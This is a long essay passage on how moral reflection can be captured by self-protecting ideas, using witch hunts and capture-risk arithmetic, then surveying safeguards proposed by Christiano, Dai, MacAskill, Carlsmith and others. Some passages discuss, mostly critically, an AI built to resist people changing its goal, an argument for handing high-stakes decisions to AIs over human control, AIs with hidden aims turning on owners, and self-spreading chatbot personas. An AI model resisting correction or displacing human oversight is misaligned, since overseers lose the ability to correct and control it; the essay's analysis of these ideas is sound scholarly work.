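The number of names mattered because it could determine whether a chain of trials died out or grew. Suppose each convicted witch names 20 others, and courts convict one in 25 of the people named. Each conviction then leads to 0.8 more on average, and the chain dies out after about five convictions. If each witch instead names 60 people, each conviction leads to 2.4 more, and by the fifth round the chain will have produced about 136 convictions.

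Something like this happened in and near the German city of Trier around 1590. After years of terrible weather, rumors of witchcraft led to trials in the countryside. Then a boy said he had visited a witches' sabbat and described the people he saw there. Inquisitors in earlier trials had usually been satisfied when a suspect named up to 20 others, but one suspect in these trials named 60, and soon almost nobody was safe. Dietrich Flade, the head of the university, who had supervised witch trials, was among the hundreds who burned.

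The persecutions were a disaster for the region, but they helped spread the beliefs behind them. News sheets, sermons and chronicles carried the story across Europe, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a widely used book on how to prosecute witches. Readers learned that sabbats were huge, that children made good witnesses and that courts should not demand much proof. Later hunts in Bamberg, Würzburg and other cities followed the same pattern. In the province of Holland, by contrast, people who believed in the sabbat at all often pictured a small dance with a few local witches. Trials there rarely led to more than a few executions, so outsiders had little to read about them.

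Hofhuis and Boudry propose that this process repeated many times. Folklore and theology supplied many different ideas about witches. Those that happened to cause large hunts got the most attention, so more people adopted them, and the concept became steadily better at causing large hunts.

The example of the friar Heinrich Kramer gives some support to the claim that nobody designed the result. Kramer wrote *The Hammer of Witches* (1487) to encourage persecution, but he barely mentioned the sabbat, which turned out to be the most effective idea for promoting it. A long lull in witch-hunting followed. If even an enthusiast overlooked the idea that would help his cause most, it is less likely that somebody else put the whole system together on purpose.

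### Rival explanations of the persecutions

Many scholars have thought the persecutions must have benefited somebody. The anthropologist Marvin Harris, who called them "too well designed" to be an accident, argued that the rich had given the poor someone else to hate. Others have suggested that the church wanted a weapon against heretics, that city elites wanted to discipline the countryside, that men wanted to keep women subordinate, or that officials wanted the victims' property. Some historians influenced by anthropology thought the trials benefited whole communities by relieving tension.

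Hofhuis and Boudry reply that surviving documents show people who were afraid of witches, with no sign of a hidden plan. The choice of victims doesn't fit a plan very well either. About a quarter of those killed were men, women often made the accusations, and Catholics often burned other Catholics. Persecutors seldom received their victims' property. Large hunts damaged the communities that held them and seldom happened twice in one place, so it is hard to believe that communities adopted the practice because it made them stronger.

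These replies work best against the claim that a single group ran the whole affair. Most of them don't apply to the theory of the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ. *Witch Trials* (2018) argues that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by showing how well they could protect people from the Devil. Its data cover more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries, and trials were more common where the two churches were competing for the population. The theory would explain why Catholics burned Catholics, since each church was trying to impress its own people. The officials may also have sincerely feared witches. But Trier doesn't fit the theory well, because Protestants used the persecutions there to make a Catholic city look bad.

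The two theories may explain different things. Competition between churches could explain where and when authorities were willing to hold trials, while selection among ideas could explain why the trials came to involve sabbats and long lists of accomplices.

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *What does a modern witch-hunt look like?*, traces witchcraft beliefs to the tendencies to see patterns in random events and to see intentions behind them. These biases help explain why so many societies have believed in witches, but not why hunts became enormous in parts of Germany after 1560 and stayed small in Holland, where people presumably had the same biases.

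The main weakness of the memetic explanation is that Hofhuis and Boudry support it with only a few famous hunts. To test it properly, someone would have to record which ideas appeared in hundreds of trials, large and small, and check which of them later turned up elsewhere. Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024) have done part of this by studying the timing of trials in 553 Central European cities. They found that trials in neighboring cities and the publication of Kramer's book both influenced when cities held trials. This supports the idea that persecution was contagious, but it also suggests that Kramer's deliberate efforts had more effect than the lull after 1487 implies.

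The case also does not show that culture in general works like this. Most of what people learn from each other is useful to them, and *Parasites of the mind*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), compares only certain systems of false belief to parasites.

### Why duration matters

The persecutions eventually ended. After the large hunts of the early 17th century, critics attacked the courts' methods more often and more effectively, and cities that had suffered one large hunt seldom wanted another. A society that reflected for thousands of years would have many more opportunities to fall into something similar, so its long-term prospects would depend heavily on how easily it could recover.

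Suppose a society has a 0.5 percent chance each century of adopting a self-sealing ideology that it can never abandon. Its chance of remaining uncaptured after *n* centuries is 0.995ⁿ. After 100 centuries, the length of the debate MacAskill imagined, the chance of capture is about 39 percent, and after 500 it is about 92 percent.

Now suppose that a captured society has a 2 percent chance each century of escaping. In the long run, the chance *c* that it is captured settles at the level where entries and exits balance:

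0.005 × (1 − *c*) = 0.02 × *c*,

which gives *c* = 20 percent. The society would therefore spend about a fifth of its time captured. The table keeps the chance of entry at 0.5 percent and varies the chance of escape.

| Chance of escape each century | Average length of a capture | Captured after 100 centuries | Captured in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forever | 39% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 38% | 83% |
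| 2% | 5,000 years | 18% | 20% |
| 33% | 300 years | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The last row roughly matches the witch persecutions, which lasted about three centuries. If future ideologies were no harder to escape, capture would be a fairly small risk even for a very long reflection. But the damage from witch-hunting was easy to see, and people in one city could learn from what had happened in another. An ideology might last much longer if it harmed only those who couldn't complain, if it had spread to the whole world, or if its believers could edit their own minds or put an AI in charge of enforcing it.

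Nobody knows the real chances, and they may change over time. If a society learned from its mistakes and halved its chance of capture every ten centuries, the total risk would never reach 10 percent, even if escape were impossible. Among ten independent societies with a 39 percent risk each, at least one would almost certainly be captured, but all ten very probably would not be. The long-run outcome would then depend on whether the free societies could help the captured ones or the captured ones could convert the rest.

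In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill include capture among the things that could prevent a very good future even if people would otherwise have agreed on the right values. They suggest that some ideas might be so potent that most people who considered them would adopt them, and that some of these might be impossible to leave, "like epistemic black holes". Boudry and Hofhuis use the phrase more narrowly, for ideas that involve someone in hiding. The passage concerns false beliefs about non-moral matters, but these can do moral damage too. The witch-hunters believed that murder is wrong, yet they killed people because they thought they were preventing murder.

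Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a future in which evolutionary forces lead to an outcome nobody chose, even though nearly everyone shares the same moral view. For example, everyone might want to leave most stars untouched, but the few groups that settled them anyway would end up owning them. Selection here acts on groups and their behavior, so correcting people's beliefs would not be enough to prevent such an outcome.

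### Vigilance and imperfect copying

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than talk of mental viruses suggests, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Propaganda therefore mostly works on people who were inclined to agree. Nazi radio broadcasts, for example, increased antisemitism where it was already common but reduced it where it was rare.

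Mercier also points out that people often hold strange beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, a rumor spread that criminals were abusing children in the basement of a pizzeria in Washington. One believer arrived with a gun, but most did nothing or left the restaurant a bad review. People who were convinced that children were being abused nearby would surely have done more.

If Mercier is right, the chance of sudden capture is probably low, and ideas that convert nearly everyone who considers them may not exist. But his argument is less reassuring about errors that are already established. A villager in 1590 who checked an accusation of witchcraft against everything she knew about demons might have found it quite plausible, and people did act on such beliefs when they burned witches. Vigilance can even help preserve a false doctrine, because people brought up to believe it will be suspicious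 of anyone who denies it.

In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber disputes the comparison between memes and genes, arguing that people seldom copy ideas. They hear or see something and rebuild it from what they already know. If each person in a line copies the previous person's scribble, the drawing will soon change beyond recognition. If the first drawing is a five-pointed star, the last will probably be a star too, because even if someone draws it badly, the next person will recognize it as a star and draw a proper one from memory.

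Sperber uses the term *cultural attractor* for a form, such as a star, towards which people's versions tend to move. This tendency is a serious problem for Dawkins's original theory. If people copied an idea correctly 90 percent of the time and nothing corrected their errors, it would have only a 12 percent chance of passing through 20 people unchanged, which is hardly enough for selection to improve it gradually. Boudry, writing with Braeckman in 2011, agreed that memetics oversimplifies copying and used Sperber's approach instead.

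The argument about self-protecting beliefs still holds despite this objection, because it requires only that some forms of a belief last longer than others, whether people copy them or rebuild them. Attractors may even make capture harder to undo. If human psychology draws people towards stories about hidden enemies, later generations could come to believe in witches again even after their society had burned every book about them.

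### Feedback between people and AI

Conversation with AI gives a population's beliefs a new way to reinforce themselves. A language model is trained on what people have written, people adopt some ideas from its output, and later models are trained on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this cycle could make people's beliefs less diverse and eventually entrench some false ones.

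Nguyen explains the mistake with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of a newspaper to check that its reports are true. Suppose the people in the valley put the odds that fish feel pain at 3 to 2. An AI trained on their writings gives the same odds, and each person treats this as an independent second opinion and raises their own odds to 9 to 4. The next AI is trained on what they write after that, and they repeat the mistake. After four rounds their odds are more than 650 to 1, although nobody has gathered any new evidence.

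Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis with simulated populations and records of real conversations with GPT models. They found that the diversity of ideas in the conversations fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a model and what they use it for, which could itself reduce diversity. Even a lasting loss of diversity is not yet lock-in, and people may become more alike because they have learned something.

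A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the cycle can amplify an error. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. People answered "sad" 53 percent of the time, which was slightly too often. An algorithm trained on their answers classified 65 percent of the sets as sad because it had learned to rely on their bias. When new participants saw the algorithm's answers, their "sad" answers rose from about 50 to 56 percent. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase. However, judging faces differs greatly from judging right and wrong, and the experiment covered only one turn of the cycle.

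Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot personalities that spread somewhat like memes in Dawkins's sense. She collected online cases, many involving GPT-4o, in which a chatbot took on a mystical personality and its user became devoted to it. Some of these users then posted texts that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar personality. A text that produced more devoted users would also be copied more, even if neither the users nor the chatbots intended this. Lopez looked for striking cases, so her collection shows that such cycles occur but not how common they are.

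Beliefs about AI may also be captured. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit considers the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. He argues that it is painful to believe that AI might destroy everything one cares about, especially for people helping to build it, so ideas that relieve this discomfort should spread well. Examples are that AIs are humanity's worthy heirs, that humans don't deserve to survive, and that nobody could prevent the replacement anyway. Kulveit expects cultural evolution to combine such ideas into an attractive ideology, much as the witch-hunters' beliefs came together from older fears.

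This explains why the view might become popular, but it doesn't show whether the view is mistaken. Other comforting beliefs would spread for the same reason, such as the belief that AI will never be powerful enough to threaten anyone.

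## Safeguards on the conditions of reflection

Once most people believe a self-protecting doctrine, few of them will want to correct it. Several writers have therefore tried to prevent such doctrines from spreading by improving the conditions under which people reflect. Their proposals tend to have serious drawbacks, because many of the things that distort reflection also help it.

### Separating deliberation from competition

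In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed "decoupling" deliberation from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Christiano thought that competition changes people in whatever ways help them win. He thought it also gives them reasons to rely on the first AI available, even if they don't trust its judgment, and to adopt the ideologies that spread best.

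Suppose the valley's two assemblies, East and West, compete for the same land. East wants to spend a year working out what it owes to pigs, but West would use that year to build granaries, so East keeps postponing the question. After a few decades, East's members admire people who get things done, are impatient with anyone who raises doubts, and no longer care about pigs, though nobody has given them a reason to stop.

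To pause their rivalry, the assemblies would have to agree to stop economic development as well as fighting, since anything either side built might give it an advantage later. Christiano thought this was a lot to ask. The assemblies could instead compete now and deliberate afterwards, but by then competition would have changed them.

Under decoupling, the rivalry continues but doesn't affect what either side comes to value. Each assembly puts AIs in charge of its farms, trade and defense while its members reflect. When the members know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use whatever the AIs have gained. The AIs would do nearly all the work anyway, so neither side would lose much by withdrawing its members from the rivalry.

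For this to work, the AIs must faithfully serve their owners, compete as well as any other AIs, and shield their owners from the effects of the contest. If the most competitive AIs had goals of their own, East would have to choose between losing to West and empowering AIs that might later turn against it.

Even if each side reflected undisturbed, the contest could still affect any agreement between them. While neither knows who will win, both have a reason to promise that the winner will treat the loser well. West loses that reason if it pulls far ahead before the talks finish. Christiano suggested that the two sides could refuse to learn who was winning until they had agreed, or could later divide resources according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing. He called these ideas "pretty weird" and had no complete solution.

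Another problem, according to one commenter, is that an AI can act for its owners only if it knows what they want. Competition keeps producing situations that nobody has considered, such as new weapons and kinds of propaganda. The AI would have to ask its owners about these, so they would be deliberating during the competition after all. The commenter expected them to be overwhelmed unless something strongly limited the competition.

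MacAskill's essay on viatopia for Forethought suggests that being able to avoid war and other wasteful competition would benefit a society whatever future it was aiming for. Christiano nevertheless expected some people to oppose decoupling deliberation from competition. People who can afford the most advertising would lose an advantage, and so would people who mainly want something from Earth to spread through the universe, since competition already favors them.

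### Whether people deliberate well without competition

Competition also reduces the influence of people who make some kinds of mistakes. Christiano imagined a community that reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions about how to use its resources. Normally, people with more accurate beliefs would outcompete it. If deliberation were completely decoupled from competition, the community would keep its share of resources, and everyone else could only wait for it to recognize its mistakes.

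Dai thought this problem might be much larger than Christiano did. In Dai's view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because some societies conquered others or frightened them into copying. Without such pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people also use beliefs to show which group they belong to. Hanson makes a similar argument about norms in general.

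Dai guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed 20 percent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid and half from harder ones. He thought competition might prevent about half of the first kind and few of the second. On his figures, competition would preserve roughly 5 percent of the future's potential value, so decoupling deliberation from competition would have to prevent a greater loss to be worthwhile.

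Neither Christiano nor Dai had much evidence. Christiano saw little historical support for permanent decline, and noted that violence and insecure property play a large part in many scenarios where standards get much worse. Dai pointed to recent political discussion, where standards seemed to be falling quickly, but accepted that nobody can yet tell whether a decline is permanent.

Christiano hoped to keep some of the discipline that competition imposes while avoiding the damage it does. For example, states could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. People who reflect carefully could also notice when a choice would make them lose in open competition and ask whether they still endorse it, though a community that reasons badly is probably the least likely to ask.

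### Limits on persuasion

Conversation is hard to classify as either deliberation or competition. East and West need to talk to learn from each other, but each can slant what it says. Each also has a reason to make itself smarter faster than is wise, either to manipulate the other or to resist manipulation. Faithful AIs don't solve this problem, because West's AI would help West manipulate East.

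The simplest protection is to stop talking, but Dai argued that people who cut themselves off also lose the conversations through which their values develop. Christiano considered a temporary separation, in which the two sides deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, and then meet again. But by then either side might have become hostile and learned to hide it. They could show each other detailed records of their time apart, but each would need a way to check that the other's records were genuine.

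Dai has also suggested sheltering a small group instead of everyone. An AI would ultimately answer to uploaded people living together in a familiar and supportive virtual world, where no outsider could manipulate them. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from ordinary people, but only to predict what the sheltered group would conclude. If ordinary people's values were later corrupted, the AI might by then be able to predict the group's conclusions without relying on ordinary people.

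One critic objected that sheltered people may be bad judges of what they haven't experienced, as Hitchens was of waterboarding before he underwent it. Dai replied that the group could seek out such experiences once it had found a safe way to do so, and the critic accepted this. A more serious problem is that the AI would have to resist any attempt by ordinary people to change its goal, in case they had become corrupt. If its designers had chosen the wrong group or the wrong virtual world, nobody outside could correct the mistake.

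Milder limits would let everyone keep talking. In the experiments on AI persuasion, telling the AI to use only accurate arguments helped, and so did holding it to human speed and length. But a speed limit would slow good arguments as well as bad ones, and an accuracy rule works only for claims that somebody can check. The rule would not affect the egoist novel, because the novel contains no falsehoods.

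In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes an independent agency that would rate AI models on how well they help users form correct beliefs and make good decisions. It could test whether a model reasons well, detects when it is making things up, and avoids statements that are true but misleading. Users' ratings are a poor substitute, since Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. But MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, in which case strict limits could do more harm than good.

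Dai is less hopeful in *Wei Dai's Shortform*. Dai thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning good, and that this could take decades. In the exchange with Christiano, Dai had allowed that people might avoid the worst losses without solving metaphilosophy first, if they could define manipulation well enough to agree on norms against it and many of them followed those norms.

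### Slow and staged change

Other proposals respond to Dai's worry that people will gain new powers faster than their values can adapt. Christiano imagined technology advancing very quickly while most people went on living lives they would recognize today. They would accept cures for diseases but put off making themselves much smarter. He thought we have most reason to trust moral change that comes from people talking, gradually adjusting their norms and raising new generations. People could later alter their own minds piece by piece and study the effects before going further.

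Slowness helps only if people use the time to find mistakes. Suppose people take ten years to discover that an alteration has damaged their judgment. If they make one alteration a year, they will make about ten more with damaged judgment before they find out. If they make one every 20 years, they can reverse the first before choosing the second. But an alteration that stopped people from noticing the damage might never be corrected at either speed.

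The main drawback of waiting is that others may not wait. Christiano guessed that delaying space settlement would lose only about a billionth of the future's value per year, so the world would lose little if everybody waited. But a group that waited alone might find that others had claimed everything. MacAskill sees the same problem in AI development, where the United States or China could gain by racing ahead while the other went slowly. He has some hope that they would cooperate, because neither government would want the upheaval of an economy that doubled every six months, and each would probably notice if the other sped up.

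Forethought's essay also recommends making commitments explicitly temporary. Major new laws and institutions would expire unless people renewed them, perhaps after 20 years or, in a world of fast digital minds, after a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these took effect four years after that. MacAskill notes that people might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever a commitment came up for renewal. Frequent renewals could bring back the competition that Christiano wanted to keep away from deliberation.

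People could also hand over power to AIs in stages. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, since they could be wiser, faster and more virtuous than people. They would start with low-stakes tasks such as running a company. Then people would make most major decisions in consultation with them. Before letting the AIs make those decisions themselves, people would look for strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy, and would change their values for good reasons but not otherwise.

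This would protect the future from human prejudice and self-interest, but the tests may be inadequate. An AI's success at running a company is little evidence of what it would value after centuries of philosophy. And to check that an AI changes its values only for good reasons, people would need to tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping people in control is also bad, because they will probably not think hard about morality or act on what they learn. If so, weak tests may be a reason to lengthen the stages rather than abandon the handover.

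### Keeping traditions independent

If everyone reflects in the same way, one mistake can affect the whole world and leave nobody to point it out. MacAskill therefore recommends that people with many different moral perspectives keep some power and remain able to argue and trade with one another. He also wants a variety of reflective processes. In the Forethought essay, he argues that it is easier to find a good enough way of reasoning about morality than a good enough set of values, because a somewhat mistaken way of reasoning may correct itself, while mistaken values are more likely to preserve themselves.

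Separate traditions would give people a comparison that they lack when there is only one. If several traditions reach the same answer without influencing each other, that answer is less likely to be the result of early luck. But traditions need contact to learn from one another, and contact tends to make them alike. Their members could partly avoid this by considering a question separately, recording their answers, and only then comparing them.

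AI could make such independence harder to maintain. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI advisers. Many people won't have strong views about which way the advisers guide them, and a handful of companies currently decide how the advisers use their discretion. If a hundred traditions all consulted the same adviser, they might be little more independent than a hundred copies of Mara.

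Protecting diversity also means protecting some terrible traditions, at least for a while. MacAskill describes a more surprising argument against spreading power widely. Suppose that people face five challenges, that they score between 0 and 1 on each, and that the value of the future is the product of the scores. A score near 0 on any one challenge then makes the future nearly worthless. If a different group handles each challenge and their scores are random, the average result is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent of the maximum. If one group handles all five and gets the same random score on each, the average is 1/6, or about 17 percent, even though its average score on any single challenge is no higher. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but would be very cautious about acting on it, because centralized power has a very bad record.

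The calculation is an argument against dividing the challenges among groups, but not against dividing the world among traditions. If five traditions each handled all five challenges in its own territory, the average would still be 1/6, and one bad tradition would ruin only a fifth of the world. This works only for challenges that each territory can handle alone. If one tradition released a plague, for example, all five would suffer.

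### Conservative and open-minded reflection

People can also protect their values by choosing how to reflect. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes two strategies at opposite ends of a spectrum. A *conservative* reflector treats some of her opinions as convictions and guards them against drift and unfair persuasion. At the extreme, she has made up her mind and gains nothing from further reflection. An *open-minded* reflector tries to learn as much as she can before committing to any view, which protects her against missing something important.

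Gloor argues that the open-minded strategy isn't neutral. Before Mara can reflect, she has to decide whom to talk to, whether to enhance her mind and what to study first, and these decisions may affect what she concludes. If she trusts herself to make them now, it is unclear why she shouldn't also trust her conviction that cruelty to animals is wrong. She knows much more about cruelty than about designing a series of experiments in virtual reality. If she sets the conviction aside, she is trusting the procedure more than her own moral sense, which is itself a judgment about what should guide her. She also has to start ruling answers out at some point if she is to reach one.

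Gloor mentions a procedure that would leave Mara fewer decisions. An AI could write a series of yes-or-no questions that sorted people by the type of values they hold, as a personality quiz does. Its designers could make sure that no set of answers led to fanaticism. But Mara would have little control over the result and might not understand it. Gloor would not want to use the procedure himself.

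He thinks that either strategy can suit a person, depending on her reasons:

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Forming convictions early | She understands the options well and can't help being convinced, or she doubts that she could resist unwanted drift | She thinks that without objective moral truth she can't be wrong, or that a rational person must have precise values |
| Leaving questions open | She is still unsure after trying to form a view, or suspects that her picture of the options is badly incomplete | She distrusts her own judgment just because others disagree, or has never practiced forming views |

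A commenter asked how it could be safe to form convictions while people are still so confused about consciousness, and preferred to wait for technology that makes people more intelligent. Gloor agreed that questions about consciousness could wait, but argued that some others could not, because someone who puts off deciding how much of her life to devote to other people is still acting on some answer in the meantime.

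Gloor shows that neither guarding one's convictions nor staying open to changing them is neutral, but the two strategies may carry different risks. Other people can disagree with an ordinary person who guards a mistaken conviction all her life, and they will probably outlive her. But if she can edit her own mind or design her successors, the mistake could last indefinitely. The case for staying open therefore gets stronger as people gain the power to make their convictions permanent.

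### Intuition as a brake

Many of the convictions people guard are gut feelings they can't fully explain. In 2018, Dai described moral and philosophical reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms, which AI might be able to strengthen. One commenter took the opposite view, arguing that reflection is dangerous because it can lead people almost anywhere, and that instinct is the safety check. People's horror at a theory that calls for mass killing is an example of such an instinct.

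In another discussion with Dai, a critic gave some support for this view by pointing out that intellectuals have often been the most fervent believers in detailed systems such as communism, while many ordinary people who nominally agreed took them less seriously. The critic compared philosophy to technology for redirecting asteroids, which could protect the Earth or destroy it, and thought that having less philosophy might be safer.

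Dai replied to the first commenter with harder versions of the case in which a computer game evolves seemingly conscious creatures. Dai asked whether the player may switch the game off if she saves the creatures first, and whether it matters if she never plans to restart them or if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game, on the same computer or elsewhere in the galaxy. Most people probably have no reliable instinct about these questions.

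Another commenter tried to answer them with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly deleting the last copy of a mind because this deprives the rest of society of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. Dai then imagined a universe containing only two isolated computers, with one creature living in each. One creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so it would lose nothing, and the principle seems to permit the killing. Dai concluded that the principle can't be right.

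This was a good objection, but it relied on an intuition about a case even stranger than the game. Dai was therefore using intuition to check an argument, far outside the conditions in which people's intuitions formed. This fits Dai's later suggestion that intuition and reasoning should check each other, and it suggests the original disagreement was mostly about which needs more checking.

Giving intuition a veto also protects prejudice. Many people once felt sincere disgust at interracial marriage, and would have treated that feeling as a warning. The veto would do less harm if it stopped people from acting but not from arguing, because they could then find out whether the feeling was a response to anything real. This rule is sensible when an argument recommends something drastic and irreversible, such as killing, and waiting does little harm. But sometimes the delay itself harms people,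 as it did those who remained enslaved while slaveholders got used to the idea of freeing them, and then the rule is a bad one.

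## Safeguards that check and correct the results of reflection

Reflection can go wrong even if nobody rushes or manipulates those doing it, because the order in which they meet arguments may be enough to mislead them. Some proposals therefore accept that distortion will happen, and try to detect it in the results or limit the damage.

### Parallel runs

One way to look for distortion is to reflect more than once. The valley could divide its people into five groups, give each the same evidence and arguments in a different order, and keep them apart for a century before comparing their conclusions about animals. If all five agree, the order of the arguments probably did not decide the answer.

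Suppose each of five groups has an independent 20 percent chance of adopting the same self-protecting doctrine. The chance that all five adopt it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the groups share a flaw that would lead them all to the doctrine, for example because the same teacher trained them. The chance of a unanimous mistake is then at least 10 percent, however many groups take part.

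| Number of groups | Unanimous mistake if no flaw is shared | Unanimous mistake with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.00001% |

Agreement between the groups is therefore evidence only against faults they don't share. After the first few groups, the valley would gain more from making the groups less alike than from adding another.

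Usually, though, the five groups will disagree. Without a shared flaw, there is a 33 percent chance that none of them adopts the doctrine, so about two-thirds of the time some do and others don't. The disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show who is right. If the sound groups all reach the same answer, a majority of the five will hold the doctrine only about 6 percent of the time. But Freivogel's simulated agents often reached different equilibria without any corruption. If three sound groups reach three different answers, two groups that share a doctrine will be the largest bloc.

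In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years, from different starting points and with different methods. If someone ran them all on one AI system, they might all have its blind spots. They could use several systems and vary how much weight each run gives to simple principles, so that some of the shared flaws would affect only some of the runs. But more varied runs will also disagree more even when nothing has gone wrong, so it would be harder to tell corruption from ordinary path dependence.

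Even a reliable result of reflection might be hard to explain. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

### Exploring under supervision

Carlsmith's ghost civilization thought experiment begins with a single ghost, a version of himself that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and replay history with changes. It isn't much smarter than he is and can't alter its own mind, so he trusts it more. He then imagines letting it copy itself, use any technology, talk to any possible person and experiment on itself. When one ghost tries something that might corrupt it, many others support it and scrutinize what happens. When the ghosts have done as much of this as they want, they report what they value.

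A crowd of reflectors, like the ghosts Carlsmith imagines, has an advantage over a lone reflector because most of its members haven't had the experience they are judging. If one ghost tried a bliss machine and came out caring about nothing else, the others would remember what it used to care about. It would reply that they couldn't understand until they had tried the machine themselves. If the others accepted that argument one at a time, the whole crowd could end up in the machine. Carlsmith wonders whether the ghosts could stop dangerous ideas from spreading, and how far apart two such civilizations might end up after very similar beginnings.

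A commenter on his essay suggested a stricter arrangement. A supervisor asks many copies of itself to enter a secure room, locks the door, and has them pursue a risky line of thought. The copies write down their conclusion, but the supervisor reads it only if every copy passes a lie-detector test while claiming to have found no dangerous idea. This would all happen in a simulation, where the copies would live well even if they could never affect the outside world.

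Because every explorer has to pass, the test could be very sensitive. If each of ten explorers has a 30 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous idea, the chance that at least one will report it is 97 percent. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless idea, the supervisor will lose about 40 percent of the harmless ideas too. These figures assume that the explorers judge independently, which copies of one mind are unlikely to do.

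A more serious problem is that a lie detector catches only lies. Explorers converted by the egoist novel will truthfully report that they found nothing dangerous, just a better view of life, which is another case of self-ratification. The supervisor could instead ask the explorers ordinary moral questions before they go in and again afterwards, and compare the answers. This would catch the new egoists, but it would also flag Anton after his winter over the mountain. A large change should therefore lead to further examination rather than automatic rejection.

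### A veto for the earlier self

Someone who is reflecting could also keep some control over what her later selves may do. People already try this in small ways. In the lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling discusses decisions, such as whether to go on a spending binge, where a person expects his wants to change by the time he has to choose, and would choose differently if he could make the final decision in advance.

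Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. To guard against this, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He then asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man making the request is only his later self.

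In middle age he does lose his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document. Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it, except when something clouds his judgment, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend never to give him. But the Russian is calm and sane. Parfit suggests that the Russian's wife may still consider herself bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and he is no longer there to release her. On this view, one life can contain successive selves, as Methuselah's might.

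In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that this reasoning also works against the young man. If nobody can bind another self by a promise, as Parfit holds, the young man had no right to sign away a later self's inheritance. His wife has probably changed a great deal over twenty years too, so her earlier promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that, by the same logic, she is now the young man's widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires. If the husband's earlier and later selves are only partly distinct, he keeps some right to release her from her promise, just as she keeps some duty to refuse.

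A stored copy of the young Russian would at least not change, so it could protect the document for centuries without becoming any less socialist. But a stored copy could protect a bad ideal just as well. In a later version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young socialist calls the older man his "corrupted later self". A young landowner who believed in serfdom could say the same of a later self who wanted to free his serfs.

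*How should we treat our future selves?* proposes principles that would limit such vetoes. A later self has a "right to an open present", a claim to live by her own principles, and the present self must not destroy the conditions the later self would need to follow any principles at all. By this standard, a stored copy of Mara could reasonably stop her from making her admiration for a teacher permanent, because the edit would restrict every later Mara. The copy would have a much weaker case for stopping her from giving away her savings if its only reason was that she used to value them more.

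### Acting only where extrapolated wishes agree

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want under better conditions includes measures of how unreliable the AI's predictions of those wishes are. *Spread* is high when it is hard to predict what a person would want, for example when there is a 30 percent chance that she will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is high when her wishes contradict each other, as when she might not want the banana if she got it but complain indignantly if she didn't.

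The AI would act only where many people's wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent, so this is not a majority vote. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely.

Path dependence would show up as spread in Mara's extrapolated wishes. If she ends up prizing detachment after some sequences of experience and despising it after others, the AI has no clear wish to act on and leaves the matter alone. But if she were captured by the same doctrine in every sequence, her wishes would have almost no spread, and the AI could act on them with confidence. Like parallel runs, measuring spread therefore can't detect corruption that occurs in every sequence.

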